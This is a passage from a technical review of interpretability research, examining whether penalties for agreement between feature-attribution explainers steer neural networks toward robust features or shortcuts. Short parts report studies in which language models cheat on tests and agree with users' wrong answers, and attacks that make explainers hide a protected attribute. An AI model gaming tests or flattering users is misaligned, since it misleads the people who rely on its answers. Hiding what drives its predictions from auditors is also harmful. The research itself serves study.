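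Sampling noise in the explainers could produce the same pattern, so Müller and colleagues checked how many samples each network needed. The default sample counts for KernelSHAP and LIME in a popular software package were too low for many of the networks, so they used 300 samples for both. On AG News, repeated KernelSHAP runs on the same network still differed considerably, so noise may explain part of the variation there.

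The pair of explainers that disagreed most also often differed between networks trained from different starting weights. A developer who examines one trained network to choose a pair for an agreement penalty may therefore choose a different pair after retraining.

### Trees, linear models and neural networks

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared different kinds of model on 24 tabular datasets. The main study compared SHAP scores from four tree-based models and logistic regression, using only test inputs where all five predicted the same class. These were about 68% of inputs and gave 93,510 comparisons. The mean rank correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression.

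The difference can change what a person learns about a decision. In explanations of predictions on the Adult income dataset, the top features were education, sex and age for logistic regression, and mostly marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, a tree model. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would see sex near the top of only the logistic regression explanation, even though both models predicted the same class.

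Interactions are one reason for the gap. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score depends only on that feature's value. In $f=x_1x_2$, with independent features that average zero, each feature scores $x_1x_2/2$, so changing $x_2$ from 1 to −1 flips the sign of $x_1$'s score. Trees can represent this interaction but linear models can't. Thackshanaramana argues that if the outcome depends on an interaction, the gap would persist even with unlimited data. The models can still agree on many predictions, because they can predict the same class with different probabilities.

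A further comparison included neural networks.

| Models compared | Mean rank correlation | Pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear with linear | .827 | 6.7% |
| Tree with tree | .717 | 10.0% |
| Neural with neural | .552 | 34.4% |
| Linear with tree | .525 | 40.1% |
| Neural with tree | .509 | 48.8% |
| Linear with neural | .509 | 46.9% |

Neural networks agreed with each other only slightly more than they agreed with trees. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that this does not fit the paper's main claim neatly and attributes it to networks settling on different solutions during training. For networks trained with PEAR, the random starting point may matter nearly as much as the choice of model class.

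The size of the gap between trees and linear models is also uncertain. The main study used a tree-specific version of SHAP for trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression. The two methods can fill in hidden features differently, which changes the scores when features are correlated. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for every model on five of the datasets, the gap fell from 0.261 to 0.078.

The paper treats another experiment as its central result. When trained on the same data, two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, while XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of 0.369. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so changing the seed probably produced the same model twice. The figure of 0.676 for different tree models is a more useful comparison.

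### Does agreement track the true effects?

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, simulated data with known effects to test whether agreement between models is evidence of anything in the data. They were concerned because, of 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME, 42.5% treated a model's explanation as evidence about how the features affect the real outcome.

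One study generated 81 datasets of 5,000 examples, varying the number of features, the correlation between them, and the number of curved and interacting effects. For each dataset, it took the ten best models, whose accuracies were all within 3 percentage points of each other. The models usually ranked features similarly, but one feature ranked first in one model and eleventh of 20 in another.

The researchers measured explanation agreement as the average rank correlation between two models' overall feature rankings, and prediction agreement as the share of examples to which two models give the same label. They used two measures of how well the explanations recovered the truth. *Direction* is how often an explainer correctly indicates whether changing a feature would raise or lower the true outcome. *Strength* is the rank correlation between the features' importance in the model and their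 importance in the process that generated the data. The table shows how strongly each kind of agreement correlated with each measure.

| Explainer | Agreement between models | Direction | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | explanations | .326 | .792 |
| SHAP | predictions | .344 | .088 |
| LIME | explanations | .217 | .695 |
| LIME | predictions | .131 | .023 |

When accurate models ranked the features similarly, the ranking was usually close to the truth. For SHAP, agreement accounts for about 63% of the variation in strength (the square of .792) but only about 11% of the variation in direction. The weaker result for direction makes sense because the measure of agreement uses absolute scores, which have no signs. With 81 datasets, a correlation of .217 is also barely distinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues write that agreement in explanations is consistently more informative than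 agreement in predictions, but in the table, agreement in predictions is slightly more informative about the direction of SHAP scores.

These results support treating disagreement between models as a warning sign. If equally accurate models disagree about a feature, one model's explanation is not enough to establish how important that feature is in the data. Averaging the explanations of the ten models helped SHAP recover directions somewhat better, but serious errors remained on some datasets.

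Thackshanaramana proposes a similar score for single predictions, the average rank correlation between several models' SHAP scores. When the score for four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when it was below 0.5. This shows that agreement predicts further agreement, but the test used no data with known effects, so it can't show whether the models are right.

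### When every model finds the same shortcut

High agreement between models can show that a pattern is in the data, but not that the pattern will hold when conditions change. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the same process generated the training and test data, and recovering the truth meant recovering that process. The pneumonia models that agreed about asthma described their data correctly, but it would have been a mistake to use them for admissions.

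Models can also agree because one feature is easier to learn. Suppose a robust feature equals $y$ and a shortcut equals $3y$, like a faint object beside a bright tag. A linear model predicts perfectly if its weights satisfy $w_{\text{robust}}+3w_{\text{shortcut}}=1$, and infinitely many pairs do. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, always reaches

$$w_{\text{robust}}=0.1,\qquad w_{\text{shortcut}}=0.3$$

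The shortcut then contributes $0.9y$ to the prediction and the robust feature contributes $0.1y$. Runs from small random starting weights end up close to this solution, so their attributions agree almost perfectly. This agreement comes from the training procedure, since both features predict $y$ equally well in the training data.

Ross and colleagues saw this in their toy colour task. The networks all learned the corner rule, so comparing them would not have revealed the other rule. The researchers suggest the other rule may be harder to learn because there are 24 ways for three pixels to all have different colours, but only four ways for the four corners to match.

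Training more models in the same way adds little evidence in such cases. Varying the model class helps if the classes differ in what they learn easily, but not if they all learn the shortcut, as the pneumonia models did.

### Choosing a model whose explanation suits a person

If accurate models rely on different features, a developer can choose the one that relies on the features a stakeholder considers important. *EXAGREE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that searches a Rashomon set for such a model, taking the stakeholder's ranking of the features as input.

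The search has two stages:

1. **Explore the set.** Starting from a trained reference model, EXAGREE samples masks, which alter the inputs before they reach the model. Each mask that keeps the loss within 5% of the reference defines a new model. EXAGREE then measures how much each model's loss rises when random values replace a feature, and trains a separate network to predict these importance scores from the mask.
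2. **Search for a match.** EXAGREE adjusts several masks at once to maximise the rank correlation between the predicted importance scores and the stakeholder's ranking. It uses a differentiable form of sorting, much as PEAR uses soft ranks. Finally, it calculates the actual scores of the models it found.

Some rankings are impossible to match. In the earlier example with uncorrelated features, $x_1$ keeps at least 84% of the weight in every model within the tolerance, so no choice of $t$ can put $x_2$ first. With a correlation of 0.95, many models within the tolerance put $x_2$ first. The search also covers only variants of one reference model, and masks that only rescale features can't make that model use a feature it ignores.

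Li and colleagues tested EXAGREE on six datasets, with no human participants. They used the order of the weights in a logistic regression as the stakeholder's ranking. The table shows the rank correlation with this ranking before and after the search for two reference models, using the same explainer throughout. HELOC and GMSC are credit datasets.

| Dataset | Neural network | Selected variant | Logistic regression | Selected variant |
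|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | .84 | .85 | .82 | .90 |
| Synthetic | .79 | .80 | .97 | .99 |
| COMPAS | .86 | .94 | .86 | .98 |
| German Credit | .06 | .25 | .70 | .70 |
| HELOC | .57 | .60 | .68 | .69 |
| GMSC | .62 | .80 | .67 | .70 |

The gains range from 0 to 0.19, and half of them are within the reported 95% confidence intervals. Li and colleagues report larger gains, of up to 0.43 and 0.51, but these are averages over several baselines, including a random ranking. They also count a closer match in the last two columns as greater faithfulness. However, they compare the selected variant's scores with the weights of the original logistic regression, so a higher correlation does not show that the scores describe the variant more faithfully.

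An explanation is more plausible when it matches someone's ranking of features, but whether the match makes the model more robust depends on what that person knows. A doctor might rank asthma as important because it makes pneumonia more dangerous. A model that treats asthma as strongly protective would still match this ranking, because the ranking doesn't include whether a feature raises or lowers risk. EXAGREE has an optional loss term for stakeholders who also specify the direction of an effect.

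### Selecting a model or penalising one

Selection fixes the maximum loss of accuracy in advance, while a penalty trades accuracy against attributions during training. Even so, at $\lambda=0.5$, PEAR's networks lost at most 1.7 percentage points of accuracy on average, so most would fall within the 3-point tolerance that Wang and colleagues used. PEAR can therefore be seen as a way of choosing from the Rashomon set by explainer agreement.

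A simpler alternative to the penalty would be to train many ordinary networks from different random starts and keep the one on which the explainers agree most. This needs no second derivatives and can use explainers such as LIME that are hard to put into a loss. However, it might never produce a network with as much agreement as PEAR achieves. The PEAR experiments do not compare the two approaches.

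Neither version selects between correlated features in the way the larger hypothesis requires. Every model in the first example is linear, so PEAR's penalty is zero whether the model puts all its weight on $x_1$ or 71% of it on $x_2$. EXAGREE can select between two such models, but only when someone supplies a ranking.

### Training each model to avoid the last one's features

The opposite strategy is to look for models that disagree. Ross and colleagues' find-another-explanation uses the RRR loss, but fills in the mask $A$ from earlier models instead of human annotations. It starts with an empty mask, $A_0=0$, and repeats

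$$\theta_t=\arg\min_\theta L(\theta,X,y,A_t),\qquad A_{t+1}=A_t\cup M_c\big[f_X\,|\,\theta_t\big]$$

Here $f_X\,|\,\theta_t$ is the set of input gradients of model $t$ on the training data. $M_c$ marks every feature whose gradient is at least $c$ times the largest. With $c=0.67$ and gradients of 1.0, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, it marks the first two features. Training then penalizes the next model for relying on any feature that an earlier model relied on heavily. The process stops when accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing, and a person then inspects the models and chooses one.

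In the toy colour task, the first model used the corner rule and the second used the other. With both rules penalised, the third model did no better than guessing. The method found both rules without annotations.

On Decoy MNIST, where a grey patch reveals the digit in the training images, the second model already matched the accuracy of a network trained on ordinary MNIST, and its gradients followed the strokes of the digits more closely. But by the last round, some models had begun to use the patches again. Results also became erratic when the penalty was much larger than the cross-entropy.

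On Iris-Cancer, the first model relied heavily on the flower measurements, as ordinarily trained networks do. Later models had smaller gradients on those features, lower training accuracy, and higher accuracy on test data that lacked them. A developer who chose by training accuracy, or by validation data containing the same shortcut, would therefore have picked the worst model. The method gives developers better models to choose from, but they need another way to identify them.

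Results on newsgroup posts were less clear. The most important words changed from model to model and mostly remained sensible, but test accuracy was unstable. The update rule treats shortcuts and robust features the same way, so if the first model relies on the right features, the method pushes the next model towards worse features.

### Training different models together

A developer can also train several models at once and penalise similar gradients:

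$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(f_i)+\lambda\sum_{i<j}\cos^2\big(\nabla_x f_i,\nabla_x f_j\big)$$

PEAR trains one model so that two explainers give similar attributions, whereas this loss trains two models to have different attributions. In the earlier linear example, a causal feature and a shortcut are identical in training, and weight decay splits the weight equally between them. With this loss, the two accurate models with perpendicular gradients and the smallest weights are $(1,0)$, which relies only on the causal feature, and $(0,1)$, which relies only on the shortcut.

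However, two networks can have different gradients and still rely on the same cue. The patch in Decoy MNIST has 16 pixels. If one network uses eight of them and another uses the other eight, their gradients can be perpendicular although both rely on the patch. Find-another-explanation has a similar weakness, since its mask may cover only the pixels with the largest gradients. Scoring whole regions or groups of features would make it harder for networks that rely on the same cue to appear different.

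### When to look for disagreement

Searching for models that disagree is most useful when several rules each fit the training data and nobody knows in advance which one is a shortcut. If ordinary training always produces models that use the same rule, comparing more of them can't reveal the alternative, but searching for different models can. To choose between the models, a person must then be able to recognise the shortcut from the explanations, or the developer must test the models on a few examples from the new conditions. Ross and colleagues also suggest asking people to label or review the examples on which the models disagree, so that they focus on cases where the choice of rule matters.

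If the shortcut is known, marking or removing it is more direct. The search also works less well when a shortcut is only one of many features a model uses. In the pneumonia data, a first model might rely more on age than on asthma. The mask would then cover age, and the next model would lose a real predictor while keeping the asthma rule.

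## Does explainer agreement favour robust features?

An argument that an agreement penalty leads models to robust features needs three claims:

1. Explainers disagree because the model's function curves and its features interact.
2. The penalty reduces this curvature and these interactions.
3. Models use robust features in simpler ways than they use shortcuts, so simplifying the model costs the shortcuts more.

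Schwarzschild and colleagues do not make this argument. The claim about simplicity matters most, because if shortcuts are simpler, a penalty that works as intended will favour them.

### Does curvature cause the disagreement?

Curvature and interactions in the model cause some of the disagreement between explainers. But explainers also disagree about linear models when they score features in different units, and about correlated features whether or not the model is linear.

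A flatter function doesn't always produce more agreement either. In the tests by Jukić and colleagues, explainers agreed less about easy sentences than about ambiguous ones, although the network responded less to small changes in the easy ones. The tying penalty nearly removed this difference in response (the correlation between the network's response and how much its confidence varied during training fell from .46 to .06), but explainers still agreed less about the easy sentences.

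The size of the response measures slope, though, and a function can be steep without being curved. The result shows that flatness doesn't guarantee agreement, but it doesn't show how much curvature affects agreement.

### Does the penalty remove it?

PEAR's networks had straighter contours than ordinary ones, so the penalty probably did reduce curvature. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not measure interactions, and some interactions escape the penalty entirely. Take $f = x_1x_2$ with a baseline of zero. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the input, the gradient is

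$$\nabla f(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(x_2,\;x_1)$$

The gradient grows along the path but never changes direction, so Grad correlates perfectly with the average gradient, which PEAR apparently uses as IntGrad. The same is true of any ReLU network without bias terms (the constants added before each ReLU), because its gradient stays the same along a straight path from zero. The penalty can reduce interactions in other networks, but it isn't guaranteed to.

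### The best case for robust features

Some unreliable patterns do need a complicated function. Suppose that in a small hospital dataset the patients aged 63 and 65 died and the one aged 64 survived. A model that fits all three must predict that risk falls and then rises again between 63 and 65. A smoother model can't fit those swings, so it relies on the general increase in risk with age, which is more likely to hold for new patients.

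Images contain more such patterns. Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to photographs so that a network would assign them to a different class, then labelled the altered photographs with that class. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images still classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, so the tiny patterns do predict the class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* later found them much less useful to networks trained for purposes other than classification. If only a jagged function can exploit such patterns, smoothing the function should stop the network from using them.

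Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, come close to testing this. They replaced the ReLUs in CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions, with a smoother function and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Setting the parameter $\beta$ to 1 gives the ordinary ReLU, and lower values give smoother functions. Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.7 reduced the network's sensitivity to fine detail by about a third and barely changed its sensitivity to broad shapes. The table shows accuracy in percent for the ResNet-50 version. CIFAR-10.1 and 10.2 are newer test sets that differ somewhat from the original, and the last column is accuracy under an attack that follows the gradient to find harmful pixel changes.

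| $\beta$ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 96.0 | 90.2 | 86.0 | 41.2 |
| 0.9 | 96.2 | 90.9 | 86.0 | 40.7 |
| 0.8 | 96.4 | 91.4 | 87.7 | 28.1 |
| 0.7 | 96.7 | 92.3 | 87.2 | 26.6 |

Smoothing helped more on the newer test sets than on the original, but neither newer set makes a known shortcut fail. The results on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, were less consistent. On the shifted test images, as $\beta$ fell to 0.8, ResNet-50's F1 score went from 27.4 to 27.0 and then 28.0, and a deeper network's went from 27.5 to 30.9 and then 27.8.

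The results under attack go against the argument, because a network that had stopped using brittle patterns should be harder to fool. Part of the drop may come from the attack itself, since a smoother network gives the attacker more useful gradients. Images altered to fool the smoother ResNet-50 also lowered a different network's accuracy slightly more, to 53.5% instead of 55.3%, which is consistent with this explanation. But more useful gradients can't explain why ResNet-50's accuracy under random "shot" noise, which needs no gradients, fell from 38.6% to 26.2% as $\beta$ went from 1 to 0.7.

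A deeper problem is that a function doesn't have to be jagged to detect fine patterns. For example, a function could lay a checkerboard over an image, add up the pixel values on the white squares and subtract those on the black ones. Neighbouring pixels are similar in most photographs, so the total is nearly zero. But raising each white-square value by 0.01 and lowering each black-square value by 0.01 changes the total by about 31 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. The function is extremely sensitive to a pattern nobody would notice, yet PEAR's penalty would be zero because the function is linear.

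*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports earlier findings that image networks depend heavily on surface statistics and that networks in general learn slowly varying functions first. These findings are compatible because a function can vary slowly as its input changes and still respond to fine texture.

### An interaction against a shortcut

A small hypothetical example shows how agreement could favour the wrong feature. Suppose the robust rule is the product $x_1x_2$, and $x_3$ is a shortcut that predicts the label equally well in training. The baseline is zero, the input is $(1,-2,0.5)$, and IntGrad follows the standard formula, which multiplies by the input's difference from the baseline.

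| Model | Grad | IntGrad | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | (−2, 1, 0) | (−1, −1, 0) | 0.19 |
| $x_3$ | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 1 |

For the product, IntGrad splits the output of −2 equally between the two features, but the gradients with respect to those features have opposite signs. For the shortcut, both explainers attribute the output only to $x_3$. A penalty on disagreement is therefore lower for the shortcut at this input.

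The preference can reverse on other inputs. If $x_3$ were −0.5, its IntGrad score would be −0.5 while its gradient stayed at 1, and the correlation would be −1. Flipping the sign of every feature flips the sign of the correlation for both models, so if the data are symmetric around the baseline, each model's Pearson correlation averages zero and neither has an advantage. But PEAR's rank correlation does not depend on signs. It is always 1 for the shortcut and, unless $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in size, only 0.87 for the product, so a small preference for the shortcut would remain.

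If IntGrad leaves out the multiplication, as PEAR's apparently does, its scores for the product are $(-1, 0.5, 0)$. These correlate perfectly with Grad, so the penalty is the same for the product and the shortcut. But suppose the robust rule is $x_1x_2 + 1.5x_1$, so that the first feature also has an effect of its own. At the same input, Grad is $(-0.5, 1, 0)$ and the average gradient is $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, so the correlation is again 0.19. The shortcut's correlation is now 1 at every input, including those where $x_3$ is negative.

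PEAR's version of the penalty is always zero for a model that uses only a linear shortcut, but sometimes positive for a model that uses a robust interaction. The penalty depends on the shape of the function, regardless of which feature will stay predictive, so it would help if the robust feature were the linear one and the shortcut were the interaction.

### Networks already prefer the simplest feature

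The order in which ordinary training learns features makes the unfavourable case more worrying. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly, but some required a more complicated function than others. Scrambling all the complex features in the test data left the AUC at 1.00, while scrambling only the simplest feature reduced it to about 0.5, which is chance. The networks had therefore learned to use only the simplest feature. This held for several architectures, optimisers and kinds of regularisation. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) defined the effect rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

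LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse almost the same contest as the example above. Every feature is 1 or −1, and the label is $y=-x_1x_2$. The shortcut $x_3$ equals the label in a share $1-\lambda$ of the training examples and its opposite in the rest. Then

$$E[y\,x_1]=E[y\,x_2]=0,\qquad E[y\,x_3]=1-2\lambda$$

Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ predicts the label on its own, but the shortcut $x_3$ does. Early in training, while the network's outputs are still close to zero, the network therefore starts learning the shortcut first, and the shortcut's weight grows exponentially.

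The shortcut then slows the learning of the interaction. With their loss, an example's influence on training is proportional to $1/(1+e^{\gamma})$, where $\gamma$ measures how confidently the network classifies the example correctly. This factor is 0.5 when $\gamma=0$ and about 0.02 when $\gamma=4$. Once the network can use the shortcut to classify most examples confidently, those examples contribute almost nothing to learning the interaction.

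LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if the share of exceptions, $\lambda$, shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as the number of features $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut matches the label and 0% on the others. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the interaction if there were no shortcut. Because $\lambda$ must be so small, the theorem covers only extreme correlations.

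With more exceptions, the network can recover. In simulations with 100 features and ten neurons, the shortcut's weights grew and then shrank, and after about 500 steps several neurons picked up the interaction. Other neurons kept the shortcut. A simplified calculation for one neuron gives the rate at which the interaction then grows:

$$R(\lambda)=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

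This is about 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so learning is more than four times slower.

None of this work used an agreement penalty. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network has no bias terms, so PEAR's penalty would not affect it if the baseline were zero. With biases or a different baseline, a penalty that discouraged interactions could increase the existing head start.

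A shortcut can also win without having a simpler shape. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes a linear model with two inputs. One is a robust feature of strength $\beta_c$ that always matches the label, and the other is a shortcut of strength $\beta_s$ that matches it with probability $\alpha$. The model's behaviour switches towards the shortcut when

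$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c$$

If the shortcut matches the label 95% of the time, it needs to be only about 11% stronger than the robust feature. Both features enter the model linearly, so PEAR's penalty is zero whichever one the model uses.

### When the shortcut is the complicated feature

Simplicity can also protect a model. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A model $p$ costs $L(p)$ bits to describe, plus $D(p)$ extra bits for each of the $N$ labels because its predictions are imperfect:

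$$\text{cost}(p)=L(p)+N\,D(p)$$

With little data, a simple model gives the shortest combined description of the model and the labels, even if it predicts less well. If the robust model takes 5,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves half a bit per label, its total is shorter beyond 10,000 examples. A shortcut can also take more bits to describe than the robust feature, and then the network should use the robust feature first and switch to the shortcut only when it has enough data.

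Marty and colleagues tested both cases with images of handwritten digits, where the network had to tell small digits from large ones. In one experiment, the shortcut was the digit's colour. Networks with few training images relied on colour, and those with more relied on shape. In the other, the shortcut was a set of arbitrary watermarks that the network had to memorise, placed in the last column of pixels. Networks relied on shape at moderate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks when given more. With more watermark patterns, it took more data for networks to switch. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

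If an agreement penalty acts as an extra penalty on complicated functions, it should delay both switches, keeping the network on the colour shortcut for longer in one experiment and away from the watermarks for longer in the other. This is an inference, because the experiments measure a feature's complexity by how much data a network needs to learn it, not by how much its function curves or how well explainers agree about it.

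Whether the dominant feature is the robust one or a shortcut can depend on the brightness of a pixel. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares standard gradient descent, which favours dominant features, with Muon, an optimiser that learns features more evenly. The training images were digits with a pixel added as a shortcut. Standard gradient descent did better while the pixel was faint, because the digit was the dominant feature, but Muon did better once the pixel was bright enough.

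Robust features are therefore simpler in some datasets but not in others. In the pneumonia data, the link between age and risk is probably fairly simple, but so is the asthma shortcut, which logistic regression captured with one weight. The correct rule for asthma is more complicated because the danger depends on the treatment a patient receives. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut usually can't tell whether the robust features in their dataset are simpler.

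### Why junk features say little about shortcuts

PEAR's explainers usually kept random junk features out of the top five. This doesn't show that the penalty steers networks towards meaningful features, because junk features don't predict the label, so the task loss already discourages a network from relying on them. For a linear model with one feature of variance 1, the best weight under squared error is the covariance between the feature and the label, so a junk feature gets a weight of 0 while a shortcut with a covariance of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.9.

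The test is still relevant to the strongest argument for the penalty. A network can use junk to memorise individual training examples, much like the model that followed every swing in risk between ages 63 and 65. Smoothing may discourage this. But relying on a shortcut lowers the loss on the whole training set, and on any test set that contains the same shortcut. A penalty could therefore stop the network from using junk and still leave the shortcut as its main feature.

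### Has anyone tested the penalty on a planted shortcut?

As of October 2026, apparently no published work has tested an explainer agreement penalty on data with a planted shortcut. Training on reasons that people supply has been tested this way. For example, *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports adding spurious features to the training data and finding that its method had the best accuracy on clean test data for every dataset and sample size.

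The nearest comparison is with consistency training, which rewards a language model for giving similar outputs, or having similar internal activations, when a prompt or sampling method changes. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested whether several kinds of consistency training would make models rely less on a shortcut they had already learned from restaurant reviews. Reviews that mentioned "ambiance" tended to have certain ratings in the training data, and the test data reversed this pattern.

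Some methods train a model on its own selected or revised answers. Across 173 runs with these methods, reliance on the shortcut fell in 50% of runs and rose in the rest. The average change was less than 4 percentage points for each method. Two other methods trained the model to respond the same way with and without a misleading cue. Matching the outputs reduced reliance on the shortcut in 70% of 20 runs, and matching the internal activations reduced it in 30%. With so few runs, neither figure is clearly different from chance.

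Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses unwanted behaviour that is brittle and reinforces behaviour that is stable. In other experiments, consistency training usually reduced cheating on tests but increased agreement with users' wrong answers. A shortcut that every training example shares could be very stable. Consistency training methods compare a model's responses, not two explainers' scores, so these results are only weak evidence of what PEAR would do.

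Marty and colleagues' digit images would make a good direct test, because the shortcut is simpler than the robust feature in the version with colours and more complicated in the version with watermarks. If agreement favours robust features, the penalty should improve accuracy under the shift in both versions. If it only favours simple functions, the penalty should reduce accuracy with the colours and improve it with the watermarks. A test with only one kind of shortcut could support either conclusion.

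### Would people understand the features better?

Agreement between explainers doesn't make a feature easier to understand. A linear model that uses word embeddings can satisfy PEAR's penalty perfectly, but a reader still can't interpret its inputs.

If the penalty removes interactions between features, people may find it easier to understand how the model uses each feature and to predict its output. In the model $x_1x_2$, raising $x_1$ increases the output if $x_2$ is positive and decreases it if $x_2$ is negative, so the effect of $x_1$ can't be described without mentioning $x_2$. In a linear model, raising $x_1$ by a given amount always changes the output by the same amount, whatever the values of the other features.

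Explainer agreement might help even when the model relies on a shortcut. Researchers caught the error in "Asthma lowers the risk of death" because it was a simple statement they could read. If several explainers all rank the same shortcut highest, a person who knows the subject is more likely to notice it. But this differs from the benefit in the hypothesis, because the model still relies on the shortcut until someone intervenes.

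No user study of an agreement penalty seems to exist, although Schwarzschild and colleagues call such research crucial. A useful study would compare ordinary and penalised networks that are equally accurate and rely equally on a planted shortcut. It would show participants explanations from these networks and count how many participants find the shortcut. It should also ask how confident they are, to check whether agreement makes them overconfident.

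## Can a model meet the penalty without changing what it relies on?

In principle, a model can meet the penalty without changing what it relies on. The penalty depends on attributions, which are only partly determined by the model's predictions on the data. Training can therefore raise agreement between explainers by changing the slopes of the model's function while the model keeps using the same shortcut.

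### What the data leave open

The curve $3s^2-2s^3$ from the discussion of RRR has zero input gradient at 0 and 1, the only values the shortcut feature $s$ takes in the data. The line $f(s)=s$ makes the same predictions at those values and relies on the shortcut just as much, but its input gradient is 1.

With more features, the labels leave more slopes undetermined. In PEAR's California Housing experiment, the labels constrain 15,475 outputs, but the input gradients at those points have 108,325 entries, seven per point. These entries can't all vary independently, because the network has only about 21,000 parameters and a smooth function has similar slopes at neighbouring points. IntGrad is slightly more constrained because, in its standard form, the seven scores at each point have a fixed total, but that still leaves six of them undetermined.

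Adding two features to the curve gives $f = 3s^2-2s^3+0.5x_2+0.2x_3$. For an input with $s=1$ and a baseline of zero, Grad is $(0, 0.5, 0.2)$ and the average gradient along the path is $(1, 0.5, 0.2)$, so their Pearson correlation is −0.52. An agreement penalty would detect a problem here that RRR's penalty on the gradient of $s$ would miss. But replacing $3s^2-2s^3$ with $s$ raises the correlation to 1 without changing any prediction on the data, and the model still relies on the shortcut as much as before.

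In this example the change is an improvement, because Grad now shows that the shortcut matters. Giving up the shortcut would also have changed the attributions, but it would have raised the task loss, which straightening the curve leaves unchanged.

### Published demonstrations

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) prove in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that the gradients of a classifier's raw class scores can change arbitrarily while its predicted probabilities stay the same. Attributing the difference between two class scores avoids this problem, because the probabilities determine that difference. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that two models with nearly equal losses can have very different loss gradients, and they cite earlier experiments that changed networks' explanations without affecting performance.

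LIME and SHAP don't need gradients, but they depend on the model's outputs for artificial inputs that may look unlike any real data. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that make an explainer assign low importance to a protected attribute even though it determined the prediction.

In these demonstrations, researchers deliberately changed the explanations. The results show that attributions can change without a corresponding change in predictions, but they don't show that an agreement penalty causes this in ordinary training.

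Training can also make gradients more informative. Srinivas and Fleuret penalised the size of the gradients in an image classifier, which lowered its accuracy from 78.0% to 76.6%. Its gradient maps were better than an ordinary network's own gradients at identifying pixels the ordinary network could do without. However, a map from one network that works well for another may mostly describe the photographs rather than the network it came from.

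### High agreement that means little

Pearson correlation is unstable when all the features have nearly the same score. Suppose Grad gives three features the scores (1.001, 1.000, 0.999) and IntGrad gives them (0.999, 1.000, 1.001). The correlation is −1, though few people would call this a disagreement. Changing two of IntGrad's scores by 0.002 each makes it 1. The derivative of the correlation also grows as the spread of the scores shrinks, so a few such inputs could dominate a training step.

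If the scores are exactly equal, the correlation formula divides zero by zero, and the result depends on the software. If the software skips undefined cases, a model could avoid the penalty by giving every feature the same score. If it adds a small constant to the denominator, the correlation is 0 and the penalty is 1.

Rank-based agreement can also rise because of features that barely matter. In a toy example from Jukić and colleagues, two explainers score the words of "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Both give "great" by far the highest score (1.00 and 0.80). The other six words score between 0.01 and 0.06, and the two explainers rank them in opposite orders. The Pearson correlation is .99, but the explainers put only 6 of the 21 word pairs in the same order. If training made the explainers rank the six minor words the same way, pairwise rank agreement would rise from 29% to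 100%, while the model relied on "great" as before.

Two explainers can also miss the same features. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example $f=(x_1-x_2)^2$ at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of zero. IntGrad scores both features 0 because their effects cancel along the path, and Grad also scores both 0. Yet setting either feature alone to 0 would change the output from 0 to 1.

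The correlation is undefined in that example, but adding a third feature makes it defined. For $f=(x_1-x_2)^2+x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), Grad and the average gradient are both (0, 0, 1), so the correlation is 1 and the penalty is 0. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ record the same measurement and always match in the training data. Both explainers would then miss the squared term on every training input, and neither the task loss nor the penalty would discourage it. The squared term would affect predictions only once the records differed, for instance after a hospital replaced one of two sensors.

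### Agreement as a sign of faithfulness

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared the attention weights of text classifiers with two other scores for each word: its gradient and the change in output when the word is left out. Attention correlated only weakly with either. They used this to argue that attention does not explain predictions, although they also considered the other two scores insufficient for interpreting a model. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) notes that the gradient and leave-one-out scores correlated well with each other.

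Later papers presented higher agreement as evidence that their methods had made attention more faithful. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) objected to this practice in *Order in the Court*. They compared LIME, IntGrad, DeepLIFT and two SHAP variants on five text datasets. The average Kendall correlation between explainers was .43 for a recurrent network but only .11 for DistilBERT. If agreement measured faithfulness, at most one of the explainers could be close to the truth about DistilBERT.

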